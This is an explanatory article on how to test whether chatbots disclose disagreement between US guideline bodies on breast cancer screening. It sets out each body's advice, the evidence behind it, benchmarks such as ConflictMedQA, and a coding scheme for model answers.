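# How Language Models Answer Medical Questions on Which Guideline Bodies Disagree

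## What the guideline bodies say about breast cancer screening, and why they differ

Guideline bodies issue recommendations for medical practice. Some are government panels, some are specialists' societies and a few are charities. They read much the same research and give the same advice on many questions of screening and prevention. On others, their current guidelines are discordant, meaning that they recommend different things for the same patient. People now put these questions to chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, and researchers have begun to test whether users learn of the disagreement. Breast cancer screening is a well-known American case. Childhood vaccination is a newer one, with federal officials and pediatricians now publishing different schedules.

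Guideline bodies disagree on whether a 42-year-old woman with no symptoms and average risk should have a mammogram (a low-dose x-ray of the breast), and how often. Average risk means that she has no known factor, such as a gene variant or a previous cancer, that would put her in a higher-risk group. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of volunteer experts that grades preventive services, recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024). The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' society, recommends one every year from 40 in *Mammography Saves Lives*. The American Cancer Society (ACS), a charity, gives her the option of yearly mammograms now but does not firmly recommend them until she is 45. *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), from the American College of Physicians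 (ACP), the society of internal medicine doctors, advises her to discuss screening with her doctor and, if she wants it, to have a mammogram every two years.

### The current advice

The bodies also differ on when to stop screening and on what to do about dense breasts, which have a lot of glandular and fibrous tissue relative to fat. Density raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see on a mammogram. The options for extra imaging are ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and digital breast tomosynthesis, often called 3D mammography.

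| Body | Starting age | Interval | Stopping age | Extra imaging for dense breasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF (2024) | 40 | Every 2 years | Recommendation ends at 74; too little evidence from 75 | Too little evidence for or against ultrasound or MRI |
| ACR | 40 | Every year | No upper limit, unless severe illness limits life expectancy | Ultrasound may be appropriate; MRI is not at low lifetime risk |
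| ACS (revised July 2026) | 45, with the option of 40 | Every year to 54; from 55 every 2 years, or yearly by choice | When health is poor or life expectancy is under 10 years | Too little evidence for or against yearly MRI |
| ACP (April 2026) | 50; from 40 if the woman prefers it after discussion | Every 2 years | Discuss stopping at 75, or earlier if life expectancy is limited | Consider tomosynthesis; no MRI or ultrasound |

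The ACR's stopping rule is given secondhand, from the USPSTF's 2024 summary of it. The ACR's entry on dense breasts comes from a summary for patients, the Radiological Society of North America and American College of Radiology's *Breast Cancer Screening*, last reviewed in December 2021. The ACR has since pressed for more imaging of dense breasts, so the entry may understate its current support for it.

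As far as the public record shows, none of the four bodies had changed its position by late 2026. In July, *When should you get a mammogram?* (Neergaard, 2026) described the choice as confusing, with health groups split between ages 40, 45 and 50. The USPSTF met on November 19 and 20, after a year and a half of cancelled meetings and dismissals. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) listed the draft recommendations before it, which covered cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression but not breast cancer.

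A woman who followed a body's schedule from its regular starting age through age 74 would have 35 mammograms under the ACR's advice, 20 under the ACS's, 18 under the USPSTF's and 13 under the ACP's.

The guideline bodies differ even on who counts as "average risk". The USPSTF's advice covers women with dense breasts and women whose mother or sister had breast cancer. It excludes women with a high-risk gene variant such as BRCA1 or BRCA2, a history of high-dose chest radiation at a young age, previous breast cancer, or a high-risk lesion on biopsy. The ACP's definition is nearly the same. The ACS also excludes women with a strong family history, so its advice may not cover a 42-year-old whose mother had breast cancer, although the USPSTF's does.

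### The USPSTF's grades

The USPSTF gives each service it reviews a letter grade based on how large it judges the net benefit to be (benefits minus harms) and how certain it is of that judgement.

- **A:** high certainty that the net benefit is substantial.
- **B:** high certainty that the net benefit is moderate, or moderate certainty that it is moderate to substantial.
- **C:** at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small. Clinicians should offer the service selectively, according to the patient's circumstances and preferences.
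- **D:** at least moderate certainty that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. The panel advises against it.
- **I:** too little evidence to weigh benefit against harm. This is not advice against the service, though readers often take it that way.

The panel does not consider cost when it grades a service, but most US insurers must cover any service graded A or B without charging the patient.

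In 2016 the USPSTF gave mammography a B grade for women aged 50 to 74 and a C grade for women in their forties, who were to decide individually whether to be screened. In 2024 it extended the B grade to women in their forties, recommending a mammogram every two years from age 40. It cited the rate of new invasive cancers among women in their forties, which rose by an average of 2.0% a year between 2015 and 2019, and new simulations that showed a larger benefit from starting at 40. There was no new trial. The USPSTF had already judged in 2016 that benefits outweighed harms for this age group, but it raised the grade in 2024 because it estimated a larger net benefit.

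### Why the same trials lead to different advice

The trials that established mammography began enrolling women more than 30 years ago, and later studies have not included an unscreened group. Their evidence is weakest for women in their forties. In the pooled results that the USPSTF relies on, women aged 39 to 49 in the screening groups had a relative risk of dying from breast cancer of 0.92, or 8% fewer deaths than the comparison groups. The 95% confidence interval was 0.75 to 1.02, which includes 1, so the trials cannot rule out that screening at this age made no difference. The result for women in their sixties was much firmer, with a relative risk of 0.67 and an interval of 0.54 to 0.83. No trial found a difference in all-cause mortality.

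There is even less evidence on how often to screen. The USPSTF found no randomised trial that compared yearly with two-yearly screening and reported deaths or illness. In a Finnish trial of 14,765 women in their forties, breast cancer mortality was similar whether women were invited to screening every year or every three years.

Each body fills this gap differently. The USPSTF commissioned six teams to build simulation models, which run a virtual population through different screening schedules and count the deaths. In these models, starting at 40 instead of 50, with a mammogram every two years, averted 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. For Black women, who are about 40% more likely than White women to die of the disease, the figure was 1.8. Some commenters on the draft doubted that this was enough to justify a B grade. The panel replied that it uses models only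 to complement trials that have already shown a service works.

The radiologists rely more on observational studies, which compare women who attended screening with women who did not. *Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations Inclusive of All Women at Average Risk* (Monticciolo, Malak and colleagues, 2021), the guideline of the American College of Radiology (ACR), estimates that regular screening can reduce deaths by 40%. A Swedish study of 549,091 women, which the ACR cites in *Screening Mammography and the Impact of Breast Imaging in Lowering Mortality Rates*, found 41% lower mortality after ten years. These figures are far above the trial result for women in their forties, and there are reasons to distrust both kinds of evidence. Women who attend screening tend to be healthier and better cared for than women who don't, which makes screening look more effective in observational studies than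 it is. The trials understate the benefit of attending because they count every woman invited to screening, including those who never came. They also tested older machines, at a time when treatment was worse. Better machines should make screening more valuable today and better treatment should make it less so, but no trial has shown which effect is larger.

The harms of screening include false positives and overdiagnosis. A false positive is a suspicious result in a woman who turns out not to have cancer. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, and it usually leads to unnecessary treatment. Doctors cannot tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so researchers can only estimate how many there are in a screened population, and the estimates are imprecise. The USPSTF puts overdiagnosis at 11% to 19% of diagnosed cancers, based on the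 best trials. Its modeling produced an estimate of 14 cases per 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, but results from individual models ranged from 4 to 37.

False positives are much easier to count. The same schedule produces 1,376 of them per 1,000 women, an average of more than one each. Starting at 40 rather than 50 raises the number by about 60%, or roughly 400 extra false positives for each extra death averted. Yearly screening adds about another 50%. With standard digital mammography, a woman screened yearly for ten years has a 56.3% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 38.1% if she is screened every two years. Her chance of having a biopsy that finds no cancer is 11.7% with yearly screening and 6.7% with screening every two years.

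Much of the disagreement is about whether saving one life justifies 400 false alarms, which no trial can settle. A body that regards a false alarm as an extra appointment and a difficult week will recommend earlier and more frequent screening than one that gives more weight to the biopsies, the worry and the occasional unnecessary mastectomy.

The recommendations depend just as much on what each body tries to maximise. The ACR wants the schedule that saves the most lives and years of life, and it says the USPSTF and the ACS agree that this is yearly screening from 40. The USPSTF argues that two-yearly screening gains more years of life per mammogram and has a better balance of benefit to harm, not that it saves more lives in total. Two panels could therefore accept the same simulation results and still recommend different intervals. The ACS describes its aim as the greatest lifesaving benefit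 with harms kept down, which fits its place in the middle of the table.

A panel's membership probably has some influence on its recommendations. Radiologists perform and read mammograms, and they meet the women whose cancers were found late. Internists and family doctors look after the much larger number of women who are called back for more tests but never get breast cancer. According to AcademyHealth, specialists start from disease and people at risk, while the USPSTF asks whether a service does more good than harm to healthy people. Doctors' screening habits also vary by specialty. But four bodies are too few to separate the effect of membership from their other differences.

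In September 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named eight new members to the 16-member USPSTF, including a diagnostic radiologist (Reuters, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee*, 2026). The American Medical Association, in *AMA statement on newly appointed members of USPSTF*, called the appointments a significant departure from the panel's traditional membership and asked that primary care keep a strong voice. If the panel reviews breast screening again, its advice could change without any new trial, as it did in 2024.

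### The 2026 ACP guideline and the radiologists' reply

The ACP published its guideline on April 17, 2026. Its committee compared high-quality guidelines from around the world instead of reviewing the trials afresh. According to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*, it drew on the evidence reviews behind the American, Canadian and European guidelines. As in 2019, the ACP recommends routine screening from age 50.

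The argument for that position is that screening women in their forties has a small, statistically uncertain benefit and causes a large, well-documented number of false alarms. The ACP's announcement, *New guidance from ACP* (2026), concludes that the harms may outweigh the benefits at this age. When the balance is that close, reasonable women will choose differently, and a blanket recommendation would overrule some of them. The ACP therefore asks for shared decision-making: the doctor explains the options and their likely benefits and harms, the patient says what matters to her, and they choose together. A woman who then wants mammograms gets them. Amir Qaseem, who led the panel, stressed to Swift in *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women* that the advice applies only to women at average risk who have no symptoms.

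The ACR and the Society of Breast Imaging responded with a joint statement, the American College of Radiology's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines May Cost Lives*. Their central objection is that the ACP weighs harms that do not kill against a leading cause of death among American women in their forties. They say that most recalls end after a few more images, that the anxiety passes without lasting effects, and that nearly all women who have had a false positive still favour screening. They also say that well-designed studies put overdiagnosis at 10% or less. In their view, waiting until 50 would do the most harm to Asian, Black and Hispanic women, in whom a third of breast cancers appear before that age. The societies ask the ACP to defer to those who diagnose and treat the disease.

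Some of these arguments have stronger evidence than others. The USPSTF's models support the point about race, but the USPSTF also attributes much of the racial gap in deaths to slower and poorer care after the mammogram, which starting screening earlier would not fix. On dense breasts, the radiologists can cite a randomised trial of women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense tissue. Inviting women to have MRI as well as mammography reduced the cancers found between screening rounds from 4.7 to 2.2 per 1,000 women. It is not known whether this also reduced deaths, and the MRI scans produced about 80 false positives per 1,000 women screened.

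The most alarming number in the statement, up to 10,000 additional deaths a year, is the weakest. It comes from a 2011 paper by Hendrick and Helvie and assumes that nobody under 50 has a mammogram, but the ACP offers one to any woman who wants it after the discussion. The USPSTF's models suggest a smaller figure for the starting age alone, about 2,600 deaths a year, based on 1.3 deaths per 1,000 of the roughly two million American women who turn 40 each year. The radiologists' figure, however, also covers the longer interval between mammograms. The radiologists' claim that screening significantly reduces deaths after 74 is also open to doubt. An analysis of Medicare records for about a million women found lower breast cancer mortality among those who continued screening between 70 and 74, but no difference from 75 on.

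The remaining disagreement, over screening women in their forties, is not due to a mistake by either side. The trials do not settle whether screening benefits these women, as the ACP says, but the radiologists are right that it still may.

### What a model can do with the question

Suppose the woman of 42 types her question into a chatbot. The answer can go one of three ways.

A language model can disclose the disagreement by telling a woman who asks about screening that guideline bodies differ and what each advises. It can still make a recommendation. For example, an answer might set out all four positions and add that screening every two years would suit someone who particularly dreads false alarms.

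A language model can give a one-body answer, such as "have a mammogram every two years, starting at 40". This matches the USPSTF's advice, but a radiologist would still mark it wrong. It is still a one-body answer if it names the USPSTF, because the woman asking can't tell from it that other bodies give different advice.

The answer can also equivocate, by giving no definite recommendation or by telling her to read more or ask her doctor. Advice to ask her doctor is harder to classify because the ACP recommends that discussion at 42. But the ACP also specifies what they should discuss and what should follow if she chooses screening. An answer that includes those details gives the ACP's advice, so it is a one-body answer if it mentions no other body, while an answer that only says "ask your doctor" is equivocation.

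## Choosing and asking questions on which guidelines conflict

A tester can tell these answers apart only by asking questions on which guideline bodies really disagree. If the bodies agree, a model that simply gives the advice has answered well, and a tester who mistakes an apparent disagreement for a real one will penalise that model for hiding a dispute that doesn't exist. Each question therefore needs two recommendations that are both in force, apply to the same patient and call for different actions.

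### Apparent conflicts

The easiest mistake is to treat an outdated guideline and its replacement as a disagreement. For example, the USPSTF changed its recommendation on mammography for women in their forties between 2016 and 2024. A model that presents the 2016 advice as current is out of date and should not get credit for presenting another view.

Guideline updates can also narrow a conflict. *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements. Preliminary Report and Discussion* (2018), a paper on representing contradictory advice in formal logic, gives an example from HIV treatment. The World Health Organization used to recommend starting drugs once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below 350, then moved closer to the American guideline. A question written before that change would test for a wider disagreement than the one that remained. Researchers need to record the date of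 every guideline behind a question set and check for updates before each round of testing.

Advice for different patients can also look like conflict. For example, one blood pressure target is below 140/90 for people with uncomplicated high blood pressure, and another is below 130/80 for people who also have chronic kidney disease. Both appear in Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues' (2025) review of guidelines on preventing first heart attacks and strokes, *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*. In breast screening, the USPSTF and the ACS define average risk differently, so a question about a woman with a strong family history may create a false conflict between them.

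Finally, two bodies may give the same advice in different words. A limit of 2 grams of sodium a day, for example, is the same as a limit of 5 grams of salt. One guideline in the review allows up to 6 grams of salt. That is a real difference, but it is a poor basis for a question because few people could act on a single gram.

### What real conflicts are about

Real conflicts between guidelines involve different kinds of disagreement, and a question has to be worded to match the kind it covers. The breast screening guidelines include an example of each.

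| Conflict over | Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting age | Should I have mammograms at 42? | Yes (USPSTF, ACR) | Discuss it with your doctor, then decide (ACP) |
| Interval | How often should I have one at 52? | Every year (ACR, ACS) | Every two years (USPSTF, ACP) |
| Stopping age | I'm 76 and healthy. Should I carry on? | Yes (ACR) | Discuss stopping (ACP) |
| Choice of test | Which extra scan should I consider for dense breasts? | Perhaps ultrasound (ACR) | Perhaps tomosynthesis, but not ultrasound (ACP) |
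| "Insufficient evidence" against a firm recommendation | Should I have an MRI because my breasts are dense? | Too little evidence to say (USPSTF) | No (ACP) |

Heart disease prevention has similar conflicts. According to Bredehorst and colleagues, guidelines generally agree that doctors should assess risk in people over 40, but some recommend starting in the twenties or thirties. One recommends an assessment every year, while another recommends repeating it only if the person has declined treatment. They agree that doctors should use a standard risk calculator but recommend different ones.

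The last row of the table is a borderline case. A body that finds too little evidence takes no position, so it doesn't contradict one that makes a recommendation, but the patient still gets different advice from each. For example, one guideline suggests considering a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) for people aged 75 and over who don't have diabetes and whose ten-year risk is at least 7.5%, whereas the USPSTF finds too little evidence to weigh benefit against harm. These questions are worth including but should be scored separately, because a model can make an error specific to them by reporting "too little evidence" as advice against.

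### How common conflict is

Guidelines conflict often enough to give a tester plenty of questions, though strong conflict is much rarer than one would expect from the headline figures. Bredehorst and colleagues screened 5,123 references and kept 26 unexpired guidelines from 15 organisations. They extracted 581 recommendations and grouped those that answered the same clinical question into 124 clusters. The recommendations were consistent in 44 clusters (35%) and inconsistent in 80. Another 136 topics appeared in only one guideline, so they could not be compared.

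The 80 inconsistent clusters need screening before serving as test questions. The reviewers rated 57 of them as low in inconsistency and only 11, or 9% of all clusters, as high. Their ratings also considered how each body graded its evidence, so two guidelines could make nearly the same recommendation and still count as somewhat inconsistent. The reviewers defined narrower clusters for drugs, which they say pushed more of those clusters to one extreme or the other.

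Even the topics in the "high" inconsistency group need checking by hand. One is statin dosage, where the review contrasts a guideline recommending high doses with one recommending low to moderate doses. But the high doses are for people with very high LDL cholesterol, and the lower ones are for people with at least one risk factor and a ten-year risk of 10% or more, so much of the contrast may come from the difference in patients. In another, the guidelines do disagree about whether health services should look for people at risk systematically or only when they happen to visit, but patients are unlikely to ask a chatbot about that.

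Aspirin for people who have never had a heart attack or stroke makes a better question. Three guidelines strongly advise against it, and three base the decision on the person's age and risk. The guidelines in the review agree on other questions, for example that doctors should not routinely prescribe nicotinic acid to prevent a first heart attack. These questions can serve as controls to detect a model that has learned to say experts disagree whether or not they do.

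The four consistent recommendations with the strongest evidence all concern drugs. Risk assessment, the part of the review closest to screening, had the least agreement, with only 6 of its 24 clusters consistent. This fits the American dispute over mammograms, but the review covers one field of medicine, so its 35% figure can't be taken as the rate of agreement across all of prevention.

Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, used a stricter method to count conflicts among 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. A language model rewrote each recommendation as a logical rule (if the patient has these conditions, take this action), and a logic program compared the rules in pairs. In 37 pairs, the recommendations gave opposite instructions for exactly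 the same patients, such as continuing or stopping the drug in people on dialysis. In 115 pairs, one recommendation's patients were a subset of the other's. The remaining 2,442 conflicts arose only in people who met two separate conditions at once, such as a patient who should take the drug for kidney disease but can't because of low blood pressure.

The 37 are the clearest cases for testing disclosure. Most of the 2,442 are conflicts between two pieces of advice that were each written without the other in mind. A tester who adds a second illness to make a question more realistic may accidentally create this kind of conflict.

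The same study gives reason not to rely on a chatbot to find conflicts. On 226 labelled pairs of rules, GPT-5 found only 19% of the conflicts, although three-quarters of those it reported were real. Xie and Du's own system found 90%. The comparison favours their system, because they built the labelled set from its output before experts corrected it, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Of the 111 rules their system got wrong, 63 had lost part of their context, such as a heading that limited the advice to people with type 2 diabetes, without which the advice appears to apply to everyone.

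### Constructed conflicts: the ConflictMedQA benchmark

A tester can write the opposing advice instead of searching for real disagreements. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, for a benchmark they first called DriftMedQA and later ConflictMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025. They then wrote a "pseudo-outdated" version of each by hand that contradicted the original.

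They changed the recommendations in five ways. They changed only the strength of the advice in 53 pairs, for example from "may consider" to "should recommend". They swapped one treatment for another in 46 pairs, moved a diagnostic threshold in 42, and changed how care was delivered or monitored in 32. They changed which patients the advice covered in the other 22, for example from adults under 60 to adults under 70.

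A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then turned each version into 11 short stories about a patient. One was neutral, and each of the other ten added a possible source of bias, such as the patient's own diagnosis, income or ethnicity. The 195 pairs, with two versions per pair and 11 stories per version, produced 4,290 scenarios. The tested models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

The first score measures alignment with current guidelines. It averages the share of current recommendations that a model endorses and the share of pseudo-outdated ones that it rejects. The second measures self-contradiction. Among the pairs where a model endorses at least one version, it gives the share where the model endorses both:

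$$\text{conflict ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs with both versions endorsed}}{\text{pairs with at least one version endorsed}}$$

GPT-4o had the best alignment of the seven models, at 0.65. It endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Llama-3.3-70B came second with 0.61, and Qwen2.5-72B third with 0.60. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% of the current advice and rejected 28% of the altered advice. These are poor results, because a model that endorsed all the advice, current and altered, would score 0.5.

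The small Ministral-8B did best at rejection, with 80%, and had the lowest conflict ratio, 0.34. Gemma-2-27B came second on both measures, with 68% and 0.39. Ministral-8B's low conflict ratio probably reflects a tendency to reject advice in general rather than better knowledge of the guidelines. It was not in the top three for alignment, so with 80% rejection it can have endorsed no more than about 40% of the current advice, and a model that endorses little will rarely endorse two conflicting recommendations. Larger models did not reliably contradict themselves less. Averaged over all the models, the conflict ratio was highest for changes to how care is delivered (0.55) and to the treatment itself (0.53).

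All seven models are now old, and newer ones may well reject more of the altered advice. The benchmark's relevance to discordant guidelines is also doubtful because each pair has a right answer by design, so endorsing both versions is always a mistake. When two respected bodies disagree today, an honest answer includes accepting both positions as reasonable. Suppose the pair were "a mammogram every year" and "a mammogram every two years" for a woman of 52. A model that accepted each as a reasonable schedule would count as contradicting itself, while one that endorsed the USPSTF's interval and rejected the ACR's would get full marks for an answer that reflects only one body's position. The yes-or-no format also prevents a model from disclosing the disagreement.

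The 53 pairs that differ only in strength show how little can separate a real disagreement from an invented error. The ACS gives women of 42 the option of a mammogram, while the USPSTF recommends one. Wu and colleagues made this sort of change to create an error, so their benchmark is better evidence on whether a model accepts whatever advice it is shown than on how it handles real disagreement. *Facts Fade Fast*, by Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, avoids invented advice by using systematic reviews to find medical knowledge that has gone out of date, but it too tests whether models keep up with new evidence.

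*ARCagent* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. It tests a question-answering system on guidelines for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), including those from Britain's NICE and Germany's IQWiG, which take opposing positions on graded exercise therapy. The expected answer presents both positions. As controls, one question draws only on guidelines that reject the therapy, and others cover matters outside the known conflicts, such as managing sleep. The system did not wrongly report a conflict on any question in this second group, but it works from a prepared list of conflicts, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have.

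### Wording the question

A question has to include enough detail to show that the patient is covered by every body's guideline. For mammography, it has to include the woman's age and the fact that she has no symptoms and no risk factors, such as family history, that would exclude her from any of the guidelines. Without these details, a model can reasonably answer that the decision depends on her risk, and the tester can't tell whether the model was being careful or avoiding the dispute.

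Real users seldom give that much detail. They write "I'm 42, do I need a mammogram?", and a test of what the public sees should include such wording. It is best to ask both the detailed and the short version and report the results separately. Users also may not know the technical term for what is in dispute. *ARCagent* pairs "is graded exercise therapy recommended" with "can I exercise with ME/CFS", which raises the same conflict without the term.

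Details that have no bearing on the guidelines are best left out unless the tester means to study them. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* describes tests in which models recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients labelled as high-income, a difference that guidelines did not support. A woman described as a lawyer might therefore get the radiologists' advice for reasons unrelated to how the model handles disagreement between guidelines. Wu and colleagues also found that models that judged a recommendation well on its own did significantly worse when it was embedded in a patient's story.

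The wording of a question can determine whether the guidelines conflict on it. All four bodies recommend screening for a woman of 52, but they disagree on how often. If she asks only "Should I be screened?", a model that answers "yes, regular mammograms are recommended at your age" leaves out nothing she asked about, so marking it as a one-body answer would be unfair. Asking separately whether and how often she should be screened gives a useful pair of questions, one settled and one discordant, for the same woman. For a woman of 42, the bodies differ on both, and "How often should I have a mammogram?" assumes that she should have one. "Should I have mammograms, and if so how often?" leaves both matters open.

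Questions that contain an answer are also risky. "Do I need a mammogram every year?" includes the ACR's schedule, and GPT-4o endorsed about 60% of the altered advice in ConflictMedQA, which suggests that some models would simply agree. The tester also should not ask whether guidelines differ, unless the aim is to test the model's knowledge, because a model that can list all four positions on request may still mention only one to a woman who asks what to do.

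More elaborate instructions can improve results, and prompt style affects how often answers match USPSTF recommendations. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review of cancer studies, found that structured prompts and supplied guidelines consistently worked better than plain questions. Those gains are relevant to a hospital building its own tool, but they are weak evidence of how well a model answers a patient who types one sentence.

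### Repeating the question

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different advice. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, measured this variation with four short cases about hospital patients. Each case ended in a yes-or-no decision on which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ. In March and April 2025, the researchers put each case five times to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, a product trained on biomedical literature. The models had no memory of earlier runs, and each time they were told to act as an expert hospital doctor and say what to do and why.

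| Decision | Majority answer of the six models | Models giving the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a heart failure patient with haemoglobin just below the usual threshold? | 4 transfuse, 2 wait | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer? | 3 restart, 3 hold off | 2 |
| Discharge a patient whose kidney test has slightly worsened? | 3 discharge, 3 delay | 4 |
| Give a short-acting blood thinner while the usual one is paused for a procedure? | 5 no, 1 yes | 4 |

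The models disagreed with each other in every case. In half of the 24 combinations of model and case, the model changed its answer at least once, and in the least consistent combinations its answers split three to two. OpenEvidence never changed its answer, but this doesn't prove better judgement, since a model can give the same side of a dispute every time. Landon and colleagues noticed that its brief, authoritative style could hide the uncertainty in a case.

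None of the six models explicitly mentioned that the cases were uncertain. This finding bears most directly on disclosure, but the set-up probably contributed to it. The prompt asked an expert for a decision, and the researchers recorded one recommendation per answer, treating "I would lean toward" the same as "I would definitely". The cases were also more gaps in the guidelines than conflicts between them, so the models had no opposing bodies to list.

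Other studies suggest that how much answers vary depends heavily on the model and the task. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reports full agreement across three runs in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline. The review of cancer studies cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* tested three chatbots on 75 questions from the European guideline on high blood pressure. The chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, but ChatGPT's answers varied more than Gemini's.

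Five runs of a question can reveal inconsistent answers but are too few to establish that a model is reliable. A model that discloses the disagreement 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of doing so in all five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 20 runs the chance falls to about 1%. A test should report the share of runs with disclosure, not just the most common answer, because a model that usually discloses the disagreement could still give two women in five only one body's advice.

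It also helps to use more than one account. *User Beware*, a case series on drug doses for people with kidney impairment, found that the recommended doses varied markedly between users who typed the same prompt. Some of that variation comes from the models' ordinary randomness, but saved memories and personal settings can also change the information a chatbot has about the patient. Landon and colleagues removed that influence by using fresh sessions with memory off.

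### Web search and location

With web search off, a test shows what the model learned in training. If the training data ended in early 2026, it doesn't include the ACP's April guideline or the ACS's July revision, so any older advice the model gives may be due to its training cutoff. With search on, the result depends on which pages the search engine returns and how the model uses them. If every page the model opens comes from the ACR, an answer that gives only the ACR's advice may reflect the search results more than any tendency of the model to favor the ACR. The tester should save the list of pages with each answer and, if the product allows it, run the questions with search on and off.

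Search doesn't guarantee a better answer. Wu and colleagues gave models the two most relevant passages from a library of the 195 current recommendations, and the right passage was among them 92% of the time. All the models they tried this on endorsed more of the current advice, but Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B became worse at rejecting the altered versions, and Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70. The two models' ratios fell well below their starting values, to 0.10 for Ministral-8B and 0.26 for Llama-3-8B, only when the researchers also trained the models to prefer the current advice. The library held only current guidelines, while the open web also has superseded ones, news reports about them and statements from bodies that object.

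A chatbot may use the user's location to choose search results, so a question meant to test American guidelines may bring back British advice if it is asked from London. Advice can differ substantially between countries. Chapman, Breslin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk*, note that Australian, English and American guidelines on heart disease rely on similar evidence yet vary in whom they recommend for treatment. To test a conflict between American bodies, the tester should state in the prompt that the woman lives in the United States and run the test from an American connection. Leaving the country out would instead test which country's guidelines the model assumes.

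## Judging whether an answer reveals the disagreement

Someone has to read each answer and decide what the woman would learn from it about the dispute. Two careful readers will often disagree about this, so before they start they need a set of codes, an example of each, and rules for awkward cases.

### A coding scheme

Each sample answer below replies to a woman of 42 at average risk who asks, "Should I have mammograms, and if so how often?"

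| Code | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | "Guideline bodies disagree at your age. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from 40, and the American College of Radiology recommends one every year. The American Cancer Society makes yearly mammograms optional until 45. The American College of Physicians advises you to talk it over with your doctor and, if you want screening, to go every two years." |
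| Bare mention | "Guidelines vary for women in their forties, but a mammogram every year or two is reasonable." |
| Named one-body answer | "The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, so you should book one." |
| Unnamed one-body answer | "Yes. You should have a mammogram every year from age 40." |
| No advice | "Whether to have a mammogram is a personal decision. Your doctor can help you with it." |

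An answer that only mentions a dispute doesn't count as disclosure, because the woman doesn't learn what the dispute is about or who takes which side. An answer that gives only one body's recommendation hides the dispute, but if it names the body, she can look it up. If it doesn't, she has nothing to check, and the tester may not be able to trace the recommendation either, since "start at 40" fits both the USPSTF and the ACR.

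Coders should also record whether each answer makes a definite recommendation and whether it refers the user to a doctor. "Guidelines vary, so ask your doctor" is both a bare mention and equivocation, while the sample in the table is a bare mention with a recommendation. With only one column, a coder could record either how an answer mentions the disagreement or whether it makes a recommendation, but not both.

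Referral needs its own column because models so often refer people to professionals. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, and 85% of them advised consulting a professional. The share was 95% when the question came from a patient or caregiver and 66% when it came from a clinician. Screening questions may produce different rates, but a coder who treated every referral as a failure to advise could end up coding nearly every answer that way. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, raters often classed answers as equivocating or as encouraging the user to search further. A coder can cross out the referral and code whatever remains, recording that the answer gave no advice if nothing does.

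The number of guideline bodies in an answer is a poor guide to how much disagreement it reveals. For mammography at age 42, the bodies disagree about whether to start now and how often to screen. An answer that gives the positions of the USPSTF and the ACR reveals only the dispute over frequency, because both recommend starting at 40. An answer that gives the positions of the USPSTF and the ACP reveals only the dispute over starting, because both prefer mammograms every two years. Giving the positions of the ACR and the ACP reveals both disputes. To count as disclosing disagreement, an answer must therefore include at least two bodies whose advice differs, and the coder should note which disputes it covers.

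A good coding form also has coders quote their evidence. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) has its rater score whether a reply follows a guideline, mark yes or no separately for whether it mentions the guideline, and quote the exact words that support the verdict. When two coders disagree about a mammogram answer, such quotations show whether they read a sentence differently or one of them missed it.

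### Hard cases

Suppose an answer lists the USPSTF, the ACR and the ACS, but says that the USPSTF advises against routine mammograms before 50. The coder can cross out the USPSTF and code the rest. The ACR and the ACS differ on whether a woman of 42 should definitely start, so the answer still discloses that dispute. If the answer had listed only the USPSTF and the ACR, just one correct position would remain, and the answer would be coded as a bare mention because it did tell her that the bodies differ.

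Errors should be recorded in a separate column from omissions, because a single low mark wouldn't show whether a model left out the ACP's advice or got it wrong. In *Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?*, Nickel, Ayre and colleagues (2025) made this distinction when they checked ChatGPT's answers on breast and prostate screening against 60 criteria. Of the 14 criteria that earned no marks, ChatGPT had left out eight and contradicted the USPSTF on six.

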